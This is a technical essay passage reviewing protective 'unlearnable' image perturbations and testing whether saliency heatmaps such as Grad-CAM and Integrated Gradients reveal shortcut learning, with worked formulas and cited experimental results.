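In the last two test sets, Zhu and colleagues added random values up to four times as large as the perturbation. Their formula, read literally, applies one random value to the whole picture, which would only make it slightly brighter or darker. But NTGA and autoregressive noise still worked after a brightness change four times larger and failed in these two test sets, so the team almost certainly drew a separate value for each pixel.

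The seven perturbations responded very differently. With values of ±32/255, accuracy stayed at 99.20% for class-wise error-minimising noise and 78.78% for patterns made of 16 uniform regions. It fell to about 10% for autoregressive noise, 11% for NTGA and 17.96% for the class-wise coin-toss noise. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the injected noise is very hard to destroy, but this holds for only four of the seven.

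A network that fails on these sets relied on the perturbation, as the swap had already shown. Autoregressive noise is an easy case because it encodes the label in an exact relation between neighbouring pixels, and random values break that relation everywhere.

The coin-toss noise is more surprising, because the label is still easy to recover. Suppose we score each picture by its inner product with the ten class patterns, as in the separability proof. With $d$ pixel values and noise of size $\epsilon$, the right class leads a wrong one by about $d\epsilon^2$. Random values of $\pm 4\epsilon$ typically change that lead by $\sqrt{32d}\,\epsilon^2$. The ratio is

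$$\frac{d\epsilon^2}{\sqrt{32d}\,\epsilon^2} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{32}} = \sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$$

for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A fluctuation of almost ten times the typical size is so rare that this simple classifier would get practically every picture right. ResNet-18 got 17.96%. The label was still in the input, but the network's way of detecting it no longer worked.

Patterns made of larger regions probably do better because random values cancel when a network averages over neighbouring pixels. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) compares perturbations after a filter removes all but the coarsest detail from the images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy was above 60% for most earlier methods but around 10% for a new perturbation spread over both coarse and fine detail. This suggests that most of the earlier methods depend on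 fine detail.

### A perturbation that fails the swap

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested newer methods by giving each image a perturbation drawn at random from the whole training set and counting how often the network predicted the perturbation's label. About one image in ten gets a perturbation from its own class, so a network that used only the image content would predict the perturbation's label about 10% of the time.

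On clean test images with these random perturbations added, the network trained with autoregressive noise predicted the perturbation's label 99.52% of the time, compared with 96.36% for Liu and colleagues' own perturbations, which they build from a linear classifier, and 88.49% for NTGA. These perturbations all came from the training set, so each network had already trained on every pattern with its label, and some of the accuracy could come from memorizing individual patterns. Testing on new perturbations would rule that out, and they are easy to produce for methods that generate them from a rule.

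With the noise made to survive adversarial training, by contrast, only 17.97% of the network's predictions matched the swapped perturbation. The network scored 20.02% on the clean originals of its training images, so it had not learned to classify by content either.

This noise is an exception to the usual pattern. A linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from the noise alone, and training on it ruins accuracy on clean images, but adding it to another photograph does not make the network predict the noise's label. Perhaps the network learned to respond to each perturbation in combination with the image it was made for. Testing the network on the noise alone would help check this. Whatever the explanation, a swap can fail even when a linear classifier fits the noise perfectly, so a failed swap does not show that the network relies on image content.

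### Shifting the brightness of protected images

A swap requires the perturbation, which someone who scraped the images usually doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues offer a test that uses only the images and a large change in brightness.

They split the suspect images into a training part and a validation part, add or subtract 0.5 from every pixel value in the training part, and train a ResNet-18 on it. If accuracy on the validation part exceeds 70%, they conclude the set is protected. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 42.12% after brightening and 49.08% after darkening. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, it was 100% and 97.85%. NTGA gave 95.26% and 90.82%, and autoregressive noise gave 99.82% and 90.96%. The shift is about 16 times the largest change the noise makes to any pixel value.

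Zhu and colleagues also present these numbers as accuracies on shifted images, as if they had changed the brightness only after training. But the numbers are identical to those from the detection procedure, which trains on shifted images. They therefore show that a network can learn the noise despite the shift, but not how a network trained at normal brightness reacts to shifted photographs. The noise-only sets do test a shift applied after training, but they contain no photographs.

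They say the shift destroys the images' original features and leaves the noise intact. That is doubtful, because adding the same number to every pixel preserves the differences between them, unless the program clips values outside the normal range. By their description, the validation images keep their original brightness. The clean network probably does badly because it is trained at one brightness and tested at another, while a rule learned from the noise still works when the brightness changes.

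The test is still useful for detection. Across three image collections, the darkening version missed one protected set and the brightening version missed two. Darkening also worked when only 60% of the images were protected, with accuracies between 73.06% and 78.77% for the five perturbations tested. At 40%, three of the five fell below the threshold. A positive result shows that the set contains something unusually easy to learn, but swapping is needed to confirm what it is.

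### Protecting only some of the images

The swaps above used networks trained on fully protected data. To find out when networks come to rely mainly on a shortcut, Yu and colleagues varied how much of the training set they protected and tested the networks on clean images.

They first protected every image in some classes and none in the others. With error-minimising noise on one, three or five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on the protected classes was 2.4%, 1.1% and 3.1%. Accuracy on the other classes stayed between 93.8% and 94.6%. Their synthetic patches gave almost the same results.

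Accuracy on the protected classes is below the 10% expected from guessing, which makes sense. If only the birds are protected, every training image without noise belongs to another class, so the network assigns a clean bird to one of those classes. Liu and colleagues also protected only the birds, using their own method, and found that the network was uncertain about clean birds but stayed accurate and confident on everything else.

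Protection can work even when the protected classes are a tiny part of the data. Yu and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on 10,575 people and protected the pictures of only 50. The network recognised 13.6% of the clean test images of those 50 people, compared with more than 80% for everyone else.

The result is very different when the protected images are spread at random over all classes. With error-minimising noise on 90% of CIFAR-10, the network reached 85.2% accuracy. A network trained on only the clean 10% reached 82.6%, so the 45,000 protected images added just 2.6 points. Adversarial examples gave 85.3% and synthetic patches 85.7%. The protection therefore depends on how completely the noise covers each class. Protecting half a percent of the people largely hid them, but protecting 90% of every class lowered accuracy by only about nine points compared with training on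 a fully clean set.

When every class includes some clean images, as in Huang and colleagues' test with 80% of the images protected, the network has to learn content, because a rule based on the noise can't lower the loss on the clean images. Even 500 clean images per class were enough for 82.6% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues write this out for a single training step. Let $\alpha$ be the protected share, $L_u$ the loss on protected images and $L_c$ the loss on clean ones. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the clean loss by approximately

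$$\Delta L_c = -\eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \big[\alpha \nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the gradients for the two kinds of image are at right angles, their dot product is zero and only $-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$ remains. The network then learns from the clean images as if the protected ones were absent, but with smaller steps.

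Whether the gradients are at right angles depends on the stage of training. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they point the same way. By the tenth pass through the data, it was close to 0 for all eight methods tested. But for autoregressive noise it was 1.000 after the first two passes and still 0.971 after the fourth, so early in training the protected images pushed the network in the same direction as clean ones. These measurements come from networks trained on fully protected data, while the formula describes a mixture of protected and clean data.

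Protected images can contribute something to training. In Liu and colleagues' runs with 90% of the images protected, error-minimising noise gave 70.37% accuracy, compared with 69.36% for the clean tenth alone, a difference within the variation between runs. Adversarial examples gave 80.4%, compared with 71.08%. That gain is too large to dismiss, and it fits the earlier finding that these perturbations contain real features of the classes.

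The results above come from networks trained from scratch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that a network already trained on other images can get around the planted shortcut because it starts with useful features for recognising content.

A network can classify clean images accurately by their content and still follow the noise when it conflicts with that content. Huang and colleagues' trigger experiment, described earlier, was effectively a swap on networks trained on partly protected data. Error-maximising noise usually changed the network's prediction, even when only a small share of the training data carried it.

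## Heatmaps of models trained on protected images

A saliency map requires only the trained network and an image, unlike a swap. It scores each part of the image by its estimated influence on the network's output, and is usually drawn as a heatmap. Papers on protective perturbations often print a few heatmaps side by side. If the heatmap highlights the object for a network trained on clean images but another area for a network trained on protected images, the usual interpretation is that the second network learned the perturbation instead of the content. Whether that interpretation is justified depends a lot on how the scores are calculated.

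### Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients

The simplest method is the plain gradient map. Let $y^c(x)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$. The heat at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_{r}\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ijr}}\right|$$

where $r$ runs over the three colour channels. The derivative measures how fast the score changes as the pixel value changes, so a pixel is hot if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. This can differ from the pixel's contribution to the score. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to half brightness and stays flat above that. For a bright pixel the derivative is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the score.

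Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input $x'$, often a black image, to the actual one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Programs approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. The results for all pixel values add up to the difference in score, $y^c(x) - y^c(x')$. For text, the path runs through the lists of numbers that represent the words, and the program adds up the results over each word's list.

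Both methods can mislead when the shortcut covers the whole image. Consider the classifier from the separability proof, which takes the inner product of a protected image with a class pattern $v$ of entries $\pm\epsilon$. The gradient of its score is $v$ itself, so the gradient map has the same heat everywhere, whatever the image shows. Integrated Gradients with a black starting image gives each pixel value

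$$v_i(x_i + v_i) = v_i x_i + \epsilon^2$$

The first term comes from the photograph and the second from the noise. For a mid-grey pixel and noise of 8/255, the photograph's term is about 16 times as large, so the heatmap mostly reproduces the light and dark areas of the photograph. But as in the proof, the photograph's terms largely cancel when added together, while the noise terms don't. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, the photograph's terms typically add up to about 0.9, positive or negative, and the noise terms to 3.02, so the noise determines the model's answer.

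### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, a common choice for images, starts from feature maps instead of pixels. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces as it slides over its input. In late layers, these filters respond to complicated patterns, such as a wheel or a beak. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one.
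2. Choose a class $c$ and calculate the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives the map one weight: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$
4. Add up the maps with these weights and replace negative values with zero: $H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\big)$
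5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and colour it.

The grid these formulas produce is too coarse to show which pixels contribute most to the prediction, although *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024), which gives the formulas, describes the result that way. A standard ResNet reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10 ends with 4 by 4 cells. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), which is about medical images, also notes the low resolution of the resized map. The smooth outlines in published heatmaps come from blending neighbouring cells during enlargement.

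A cell also depends on pixels outside its own block. Each layer's filters combine neighbouring values from the layer before, so after many layers, a cell in the last layer of ResNet-18 can respond to pixels across most of the image. Heat over a dog's head means that features in that part of the grid raised the score for "dog", but the pixels that activated those features could be elsewhere in the image.

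### How an image-wide shortcut can vanish

A small example shows what the rescaling in the last step can do. Suppose the network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights 0.5 and 1.5:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 1.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right cell is the hottest. Its activation is only half that of the top-left cell, but its map has three times the weight.

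Now suppose the network has also learned to detect a protective perturbation that covers the whole image. The feature map for the noise is 1 in every cell, and its weight is 2, so it adds 2 everywhere:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Many programs rescale a map by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by the range. The range is 3 for both maps, and both become

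$$\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two heatmaps are identical, although the noise contributes most of the score. To see why, note that a ResNet averages each of its last feature maps and passes the averages $\bar{A}^k$ through one linear layer:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\bar{A}^k$$

The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell of map $k$, so the Grad-CAM weight is also $w_k^c/Z$. Before negative values are removed, the cells of the weighted map add up to $y^c - b^c$, the class score without its constant. In the example this total rises from 5 to 13, so the noise accounts for 8 of the 13 points but is not visible in the picture.

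Dividing by the maximum without subtracting anything keeps the trace. The first map still becomes 0.67, 0, 0 and 1, but the second becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two cells that were empty now have 40% of the peak heat, which would show up as a haze over the whole picture.

The two pictures match exactly only if the map without noise has no negative values for step 4 to remove. If its top-right cell had been −1, the rescaled maps would differ slightly in their cooler cells. Real noise features also won't be perfectly even across the image. But subtracting the minimum removes any heat common to all cells, which is what we expect image-wide noise to produce.

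Rescaling can also turn a tiny difference into a bright spot. If the network relies only on the noise, the map might be 2.00 in three cells and 2.01 in the fourth. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range sets the fourth cell to 1 and the others to 0, so a difference of half a percent looks like a strong focus on one corner. Dividing by the maximum instead makes all four cells look hot.

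*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) studied how well vision-language models, which take in both images and text, recognise hidden content. Grad-CAM produced nearly uniform, fully red maps in the highest layers of two models. The team found these hard to interpret, so they printed maps from layers 0, 10 and 20 instead. That was reasonable for their purpose, and their models had not been trained on protected images. But for a network trained on image-wide noise, a uniform map may be the correct result, and switching to a layer with a more interesting map would hide it.

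### Heatmaps for images with captions

*Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses heatmaps to compare several protections for images with captions. The protections target CLIP, a model that has one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption match and less similar when they don't.

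These data have no class labels, so the noise can't use one pattern per class. Error-minimising noise still works in principle, with CLIP's loss in place of the classification loss. But every image has its own captions, so the noise has to help predict a different text each time, which is harder than predicting one of ten labels.

The new method therefore changes the captions as well. It puts three or five extra words, called a text trigger, in front of each caption and then alternates between three operations:

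- Train a CLIP model on the current images and captions.
- Adjust the image noise in small steps, within 8/255, to lower the loss.
- Replace trigger words with others that should lower the loss, judging by the gradient, and keep the best combination from a small search.

During the noise step, the program shuffles the captions within a batch but keeps the correct triggers, so the noise becomes associated with the trigger more than with the rest of the caption. The loop stops when the loss falls below 0.01. One resulting caption begins "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs", where the first three words are the trigger.

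To test the protection, the team trained CLIP models from scratch on three collections of captioned photographs. Each model then ranked all the test captions to find the right one for a clean test image. The table shows the median rank of the correct caption, where 1 is the best possible.

| Training data | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 58 | 12 | 5 |
| Adversarial examples | 110 | 26 | 5 |
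| Error-minimising noise | 117 | 197 | 1,213 |
| Noise and three-word trigger | 304 | 412 | 1,705 |
| Noise and five-word trigger | 308 | 445 | 1,883 |
| None (random ranking) | 727 | 711 | 3,419 |

Liu, Jia and colleagues made heatmaps for all of these models except the one trained with five-word triggers, using Grad-CAM for the image and Integrated Gradients for the caption. For the model trained on clean pairs, the heatmaps highlight the central region of the image, which matches the caption, and the word "glass" in the text. The same is true of the models trained on adversarial examples and on error-minimising noise. For the model trained with three-word triggers, the heatmaps no longer highlight the object in the image, and in the text they highlight the first three words, where the triggers were during training.

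They take these maps as evidence that adversarial examples and error-minimising noise don't protect the data well enough. The ranks mostly support this for adversarial examples. But error-minimising noise did protect the data, even though the heatmap looks normal. It made the median rank worse on all three datasets, raising it from 12 to 197 on Flickr30k and from 5 to 1,213 on MS-COCO. On MS-COCO the correct caption was among the first ten only 1.7% of the time, the same as with the three-word triggers, compared with 65.1% after clean training.

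This could have several causes. A heatmap can highlight the right object even if the features there aren't good enough to tell the photograph apart from a thousand others. The noise also covers the object, and rescaling the heatmap can remove a contribution that is spread evenly across the image. The rank of 197 is much better than the random rank of 711, so the model had learned some content, and the image in the figure may be one it handles well. The training loss is more informative. It fell faster with error-minimising noise than with clean pairs, which suggests the noise gave the model something easy to learn.

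The heatmap for the three-word triggers fits the shortcut account better, but it is also hard to interpret. The description implies that the image was clean but doesn't state whether the caption included a trigger. If it did, the heat on the text means that the model relies on the trigger words. If it didn't, the first three words were ordinary ones, and the model had learned to depend on their position. The heat on the image is also unclear. Grad-CAM needs a number to differentiate, and because CLIP has no class scores, that number is presumably the similarity between image and caption. This similarity may be low for a clean image without the expected noise, in which case the map would explain only a weak match.

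A heatmap from one model may also not apply to others. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned CLIP models already trained on other data, using photographs of 200 public figures with changed names. Without protection, a model with a ResNet-50 image network ranked the right match in its top ten for 80.7% of test photographs. The three-word triggers lowered this to 6.7%. With ViT-B/32, a different type of image network, they lowered it only from 94% to 93.3%.

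*The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (Yi, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. After fine-tuning on 100 protected photographs of Donald Trump, the model still identified him in 98% of test photographs, compared with 97% after fine-tuning on clean ones. The paper's own method can change only the captions, so that a caption for a photograph of Trump names Joe Biden. With 20 or more such captions, accuracy fell to 0%. A heatmap of the image probably couldn't show this kind of shortcut, because the model may well still use the face but connect it to the wrong name.

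Some newer protections try to directly influence what a model attends to. In transformers, the type of network behind most vision-language models, attention weights control how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) optimises image noise and text triggers partly to draw the model's attention to them during fine-tuning. An attention map that shows this shift helps confirm that the optimisation worked. It is weaker evidence that the shift causes the damage, because the method is designed to shift attention whether or not doing so causes the damage.

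### Activation maps for segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as aeroplane, bird or background. *UnSeg* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) protects images against such networks by adapting Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation model, into a noise generator. The user outlines an object, and the generator produces noise for the image in a single pass, up to 8/255 on the object and 2/255 elsewhere.

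They train the generator by alternating between improving it and training a second segmentation network on its output. Both are trained to lower the segmentation loss, as with error-minimising noise. At full strength, the noise made the task so easy that the second network soon had almost nothing left to learn from. They therefore use weaker noise during training and full-strength noise when protecting images.

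Mean intersection over union measures the damage. For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the results over classes. The DeepLabV1 network scored 70.6% after clean training when tested on clean images from Pascal VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects. Training on images protected by the first version of the method lowered the score to 19%. The weaker training noise lowered it to 7.2%, and a change to the labels used in training the generator lowered it to 6.2%.

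An appendix includes class activation maps (Grad-CAM belongs to this family of methods) for two DeepLabV1 networks, one trained on clean images and the other on protected ones. The maps appear next to the networks' predictions for several validation images. The text introduces the figure but doesn't describe what the maps show or score them.

These maps add little to the other results. A segmentation network's prediction already shows where it finds each object, and the 6.2% measures how wrong those predictions are over the whole validation set. The choice of example also matters, since a figure with two boats might look much more convincing than one with two birds. When Sun and colleagues protected only five of the classes, the score for boats fell from 65.8% to 19.1%, while the score for birds fell from 84.4% to 58.6%.

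### Medical scans and single pixels

With a noise limit of 4/255, *UnSeg* also reduced the score for segmenting lungs in chest X-rays to 0%. *VoxShield* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of protection to three-dimensional scans. Segmentation networks for such scans use the fact that organs change smoothly from one slice to the next, so *VoxShield* makes its noise vary as sharply as possible between neighbouring slices. The Dice score, another measure of overlap, fell from 80.0% to almost zero for brain tumours and from 88.6% to 6.8% for abdominal organs. The paper includes pictures of the noise in successive slices, but unlike a saliency map, these show only what went into the training data and give no information about the trained network.

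The one-pixel shortcut should be much easier to study with a heatmap because its location is known exactly. Wu and colleagues instead show the output of the first convolutional layer. In the network trained on one-pixel images, this layer responds more weakly and picks up less of the object. This gives some information about what reaches the later layers, but the output isn't tied to any class score, so it can't show what determined the prediction.

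Altered test images can show whether a model relies on the shortcut pixel. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* reports 86.33% accuracy when each clean test image received the pixel of its own class, and 0.86% when it received the pixel of the next class in the list. Wu and colleagues also tested position and colour separately. Training with a fixed position for each class but random colours lowered clean accuracy to 46.22%, while with a fixed colour at varying positions it was still 85.34%. The fixed position is therefore the stronger shortcut. Grad-CAM could at best find the grid cell that contains the pixel, and on a 4 by 4 grid each cell covers 64 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

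### What the figures leave out

The papers don't explain how the team chose the captioned photograph or the segmentation examples. A few examples can illustrate a result, but they can't show how common it is. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal* (2026), a study of dental X-rays without protective perturbations, instead averages the Grad-CAM maps over all test images with the same type of outcome, such as false positives, and prints the number of images next to each average. Averaging suits these X-rays because the teeth are always in roughly the same place. In ordinary photographs, objects can be anywhere, so the average would mostly be a blur in the middle.

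The chosen class matters more than usual because networks trained on protected images get most clean images wrong. Suppose such a network classifies a clean truck as a bird. A map for "bird" shows which regions supported the wrong answer, so heat away from the truck wouldn't be surprising. A map for "truck" could look different, and would be blank if every active feature counted against "truck", because all the weighted values would be negative and step 4 would replace them with zero.

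Readers also need to know whether the input was clean or protected. A clean image lacks the noise that the network learned, so the map shows how the network responds without its shortcut. A protected image includes the noise, but then we can't tell whether the map highlights the noise or the object underneath. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how much the input can matter, using a network that had learned to rely on a marker in one corner of the image. The plain gradient map peaked in that corner for 96% of images with the marker but only 56% of images without it. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 100% and 92%. Anyone running a controlled test of heatmaps has to decide whether a peak in a corner without the marker should count as a success.

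A heatmap can also depend on the layer and the stage of training. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tracked a ResNet-18 during training on protected CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on clean images rose for about three passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while training accuracy jumped. A heatmap from the second pass might therefore look normal even if one from the end of training doesn't.

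Dang and colleagues also copied parts of a network trained on clean images into new networks, froze those parts and trained the rest on protected images. Copying the early layers gave better results on clean test images than copying the late layers. They conclude that early layers pick up the perturbation and pass it to later layers. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, and by that point earlier layers have already turned the noise into features.

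### Scoring a map against an object mask

A score over many images would address the problem of selection. The usual ingredient is an object mask, a grid $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The score is the share of the heat that falls inside the mask:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}H_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}}$$

Suppose the object in the 2 by 2 example fills the bottom-right cell. Without the noise feature, the map is 2, 0, 0 and 3, so the score is 3/5, or 60%. With the noise feature, the map is 4, 2, 2 and 5, and the score falls to 5/13, or 38%. The noise therefore affects the score even though it wasn't visible in the picture, but only if the program calculates the score before subtracting the minimum. After the subtraction, both maps score 60%. Dividing by the maximum does not change the score, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

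The score needs a baseline. A completely even map scores the fraction of the image that the object covers, which is 25% in the example and would be 70% if the object filled 70% of the photograph. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so it would make sense to compare each map with a fixed blob of heat at the centre. The central heat in the captioned example would be more convincing if the model's maps outscored that blob over many images.

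Coarse grids limit the score. Suppose an object of 16 by 16 pixels lies within one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, and all the heat is in that cell. When the map is enlarged without blending, the hot area is 32 by 32 pixels. Only a quarter of it is on the object, so the best possible map scores 25%. Comparing two networks on the same images helps, because the limit affects both.

A fair comparison would explain the same class for both networks on a large random sample of clean test images, with the same layer and the same rescaling, and then repeat the measurement on protected versions of those images. A few hundred images should be enough. If the score's standard deviation across images is 20 percentage points, even 100 images would give the average to within about 4 points. Masks are also easy to get for these experiments, because Sun and colleagues used Pascal VOC and MS-COCO as segmentation datasets,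 and both have object outlines. MS-COCO was also one of the three collections in the caption experiments.

Other ways of scoring a map also have weaknesses. One counts how often the hottest point falls on the object. This is simple and works reasonably well with coarse grids, but it can't detect evenly spread noise, because adding the same amount of heat to every cell doesn't move the hottest point. Another is recall, the share of the object that the heat covers. *FocaLogic* (2026) measured the recall of a ResNet-18 during ordinary training and found it high from the start, probably because the network's focus at first covered the whole image. A network that relies on image-wide noise could get high recall in the same way.

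*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses no masks and has a vision-language model grade each heatmap from 0 to 5 for how well the heat matches the object. This makes it easy to grade many images, but the grader works from the coloured picture, so it can't recover information that rescaling removed. One of the prompts also includes the statement that the model's focus is on the object, which could well raise the grades.

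A mask score can reveal a shortcut only if it lies at least partly outside the object. *VoxShield* multiplies its noise by a mask made from the annotations, which keeps the noise inside the marked tumour or organ. A network that used only this noise could therefore score close to 100% on a protected scan.

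## Testing heatmaps on models with a known shortcut

A mask score measures how much heat lies on the object, but not whether the heat matches what the network uses. To check that, researchers plant a shortcut, confirm that a network depends on it, and see whether the heatmap highlights it. They also need a network that doesn't depend on the shortcut. If a method highlights the planted mark for both networks, its heatmaps don't show which one depends on it.

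### One watermark, three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. They made three versions of the data, one without watermarks and two with a pale, translucent logo near the top of some images. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the label. The design follows a case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps and found that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark.

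The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Guessing gives 0.5. Each value is an average over 25 networks.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
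| Images without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks rely on the watermark. The balanced networks do equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They did not use Grad-CAM. Gradient SHAP is similar to Integrated Gradients but averages gradients at random points between the image and a blank one. Deconvolution sends the score backwards through the network and keeps only positive signals. LRP divides the score among the inputs one layer at a time.

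They scored each map by the relative importance of the watermark:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average heat per pixel in the watermark's area}}{\text{average heat per pixel in the whole image}}$$

The score was typically about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for images with it. This was true of all three kinds of network, including those trained without any watermarked images.

Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the score (R²), depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% or 3%. A highlighted watermark is therefore almost no evidence of whether the network had learned it as a shortcut.

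The 2–3% probably somewhat understates what the maps show. The calculation includes images without the watermark, for which training can make little difference to the heat where the watermark would be. The share would be higher for marked images alone. Even for those, the scores of confounded and balanced networks overlap so much that the networks are hard to tell apart by eye, except with one of the LRP variants.

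Heatmaps showed the most heat on watermarks for the networks trained without them. Clark and colleagues conclude that heat depends mainly on how much a structure stands out in the test image, and only slightly on what the network learned. But the last row of the table suggests that some of this heat was justified. Those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85 when watermarks appeared, so the unfamiliar logo influenced their scores. A heatmap can correctly show that a region affects the output and still be misleading as a sign of shortcut learning.

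The balanced networks are a clearer case, because the watermark barely affects their accuracy. But even they may use its pixels, for instance to work out what lies underneath the logo. That would be useful, so someone who mistook the watermark highlighted in the heatmap for a shortcut and tried to remove it might make the network worse.

### Why bright marks attract heat

Clark and colleagues also scored two "heatmaps" made without a network. One was the image itself, with pixel brightness used as heat. The other was the output of an edge filter, which is large wherever neighbouring pixels differ. The presence of the watermark explained 51% of the variation for the image and 39% for the filter, not far from the results for the real methods.

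They inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, to separate the effect of brightness from that of edges. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks performed equally well. But Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant now gave the watermarked area less heat than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave the watermarked area more heat.

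The reversal follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the starting image. When the starting image is all zeros, bright pixels are far from it in the usual encoding, where zero means black. After the inversion, zero means white, so the pixels of a bright logo are close to the starting image and get little heat, however much the network depends on them.

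Another experiment used a shortcut that covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class, a larger drop than the watermark caused.

An image-wide shortcut has no specific location for a heatmap to highlight, so the researchers split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured what share of the heat fell on lightness. If lightness predicts the label, this share should be high for both dark and light images, because both are informative. With four of the five methods, the share rose for light images and fell for dark ones, whatever the network had learned. With deconvolution, it rose slightly for both, and only in the networks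 that used lightness as a shortcut.

### False alarms and a shortcut nobody can see

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied false alarms more directly. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each task, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

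To check whether a network relied on the mark, they used a test much like the perturbation swap. They added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class linked to the mark. They classified a network as relying on the mark if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every mark and class.

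The team tested four gradient-based methods but not Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient map over many noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the mark, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for dog breeds:

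| Mark and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network relies on it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur, network relies on it | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network ignored it. The plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. On hand X-rays the difference was larger, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones.

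The methods largely missed the blur, even though the networks relied on it. Similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.31 on the X-rays. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same measurement on hand X-rays, but the paper's conclusions follow the low values.)

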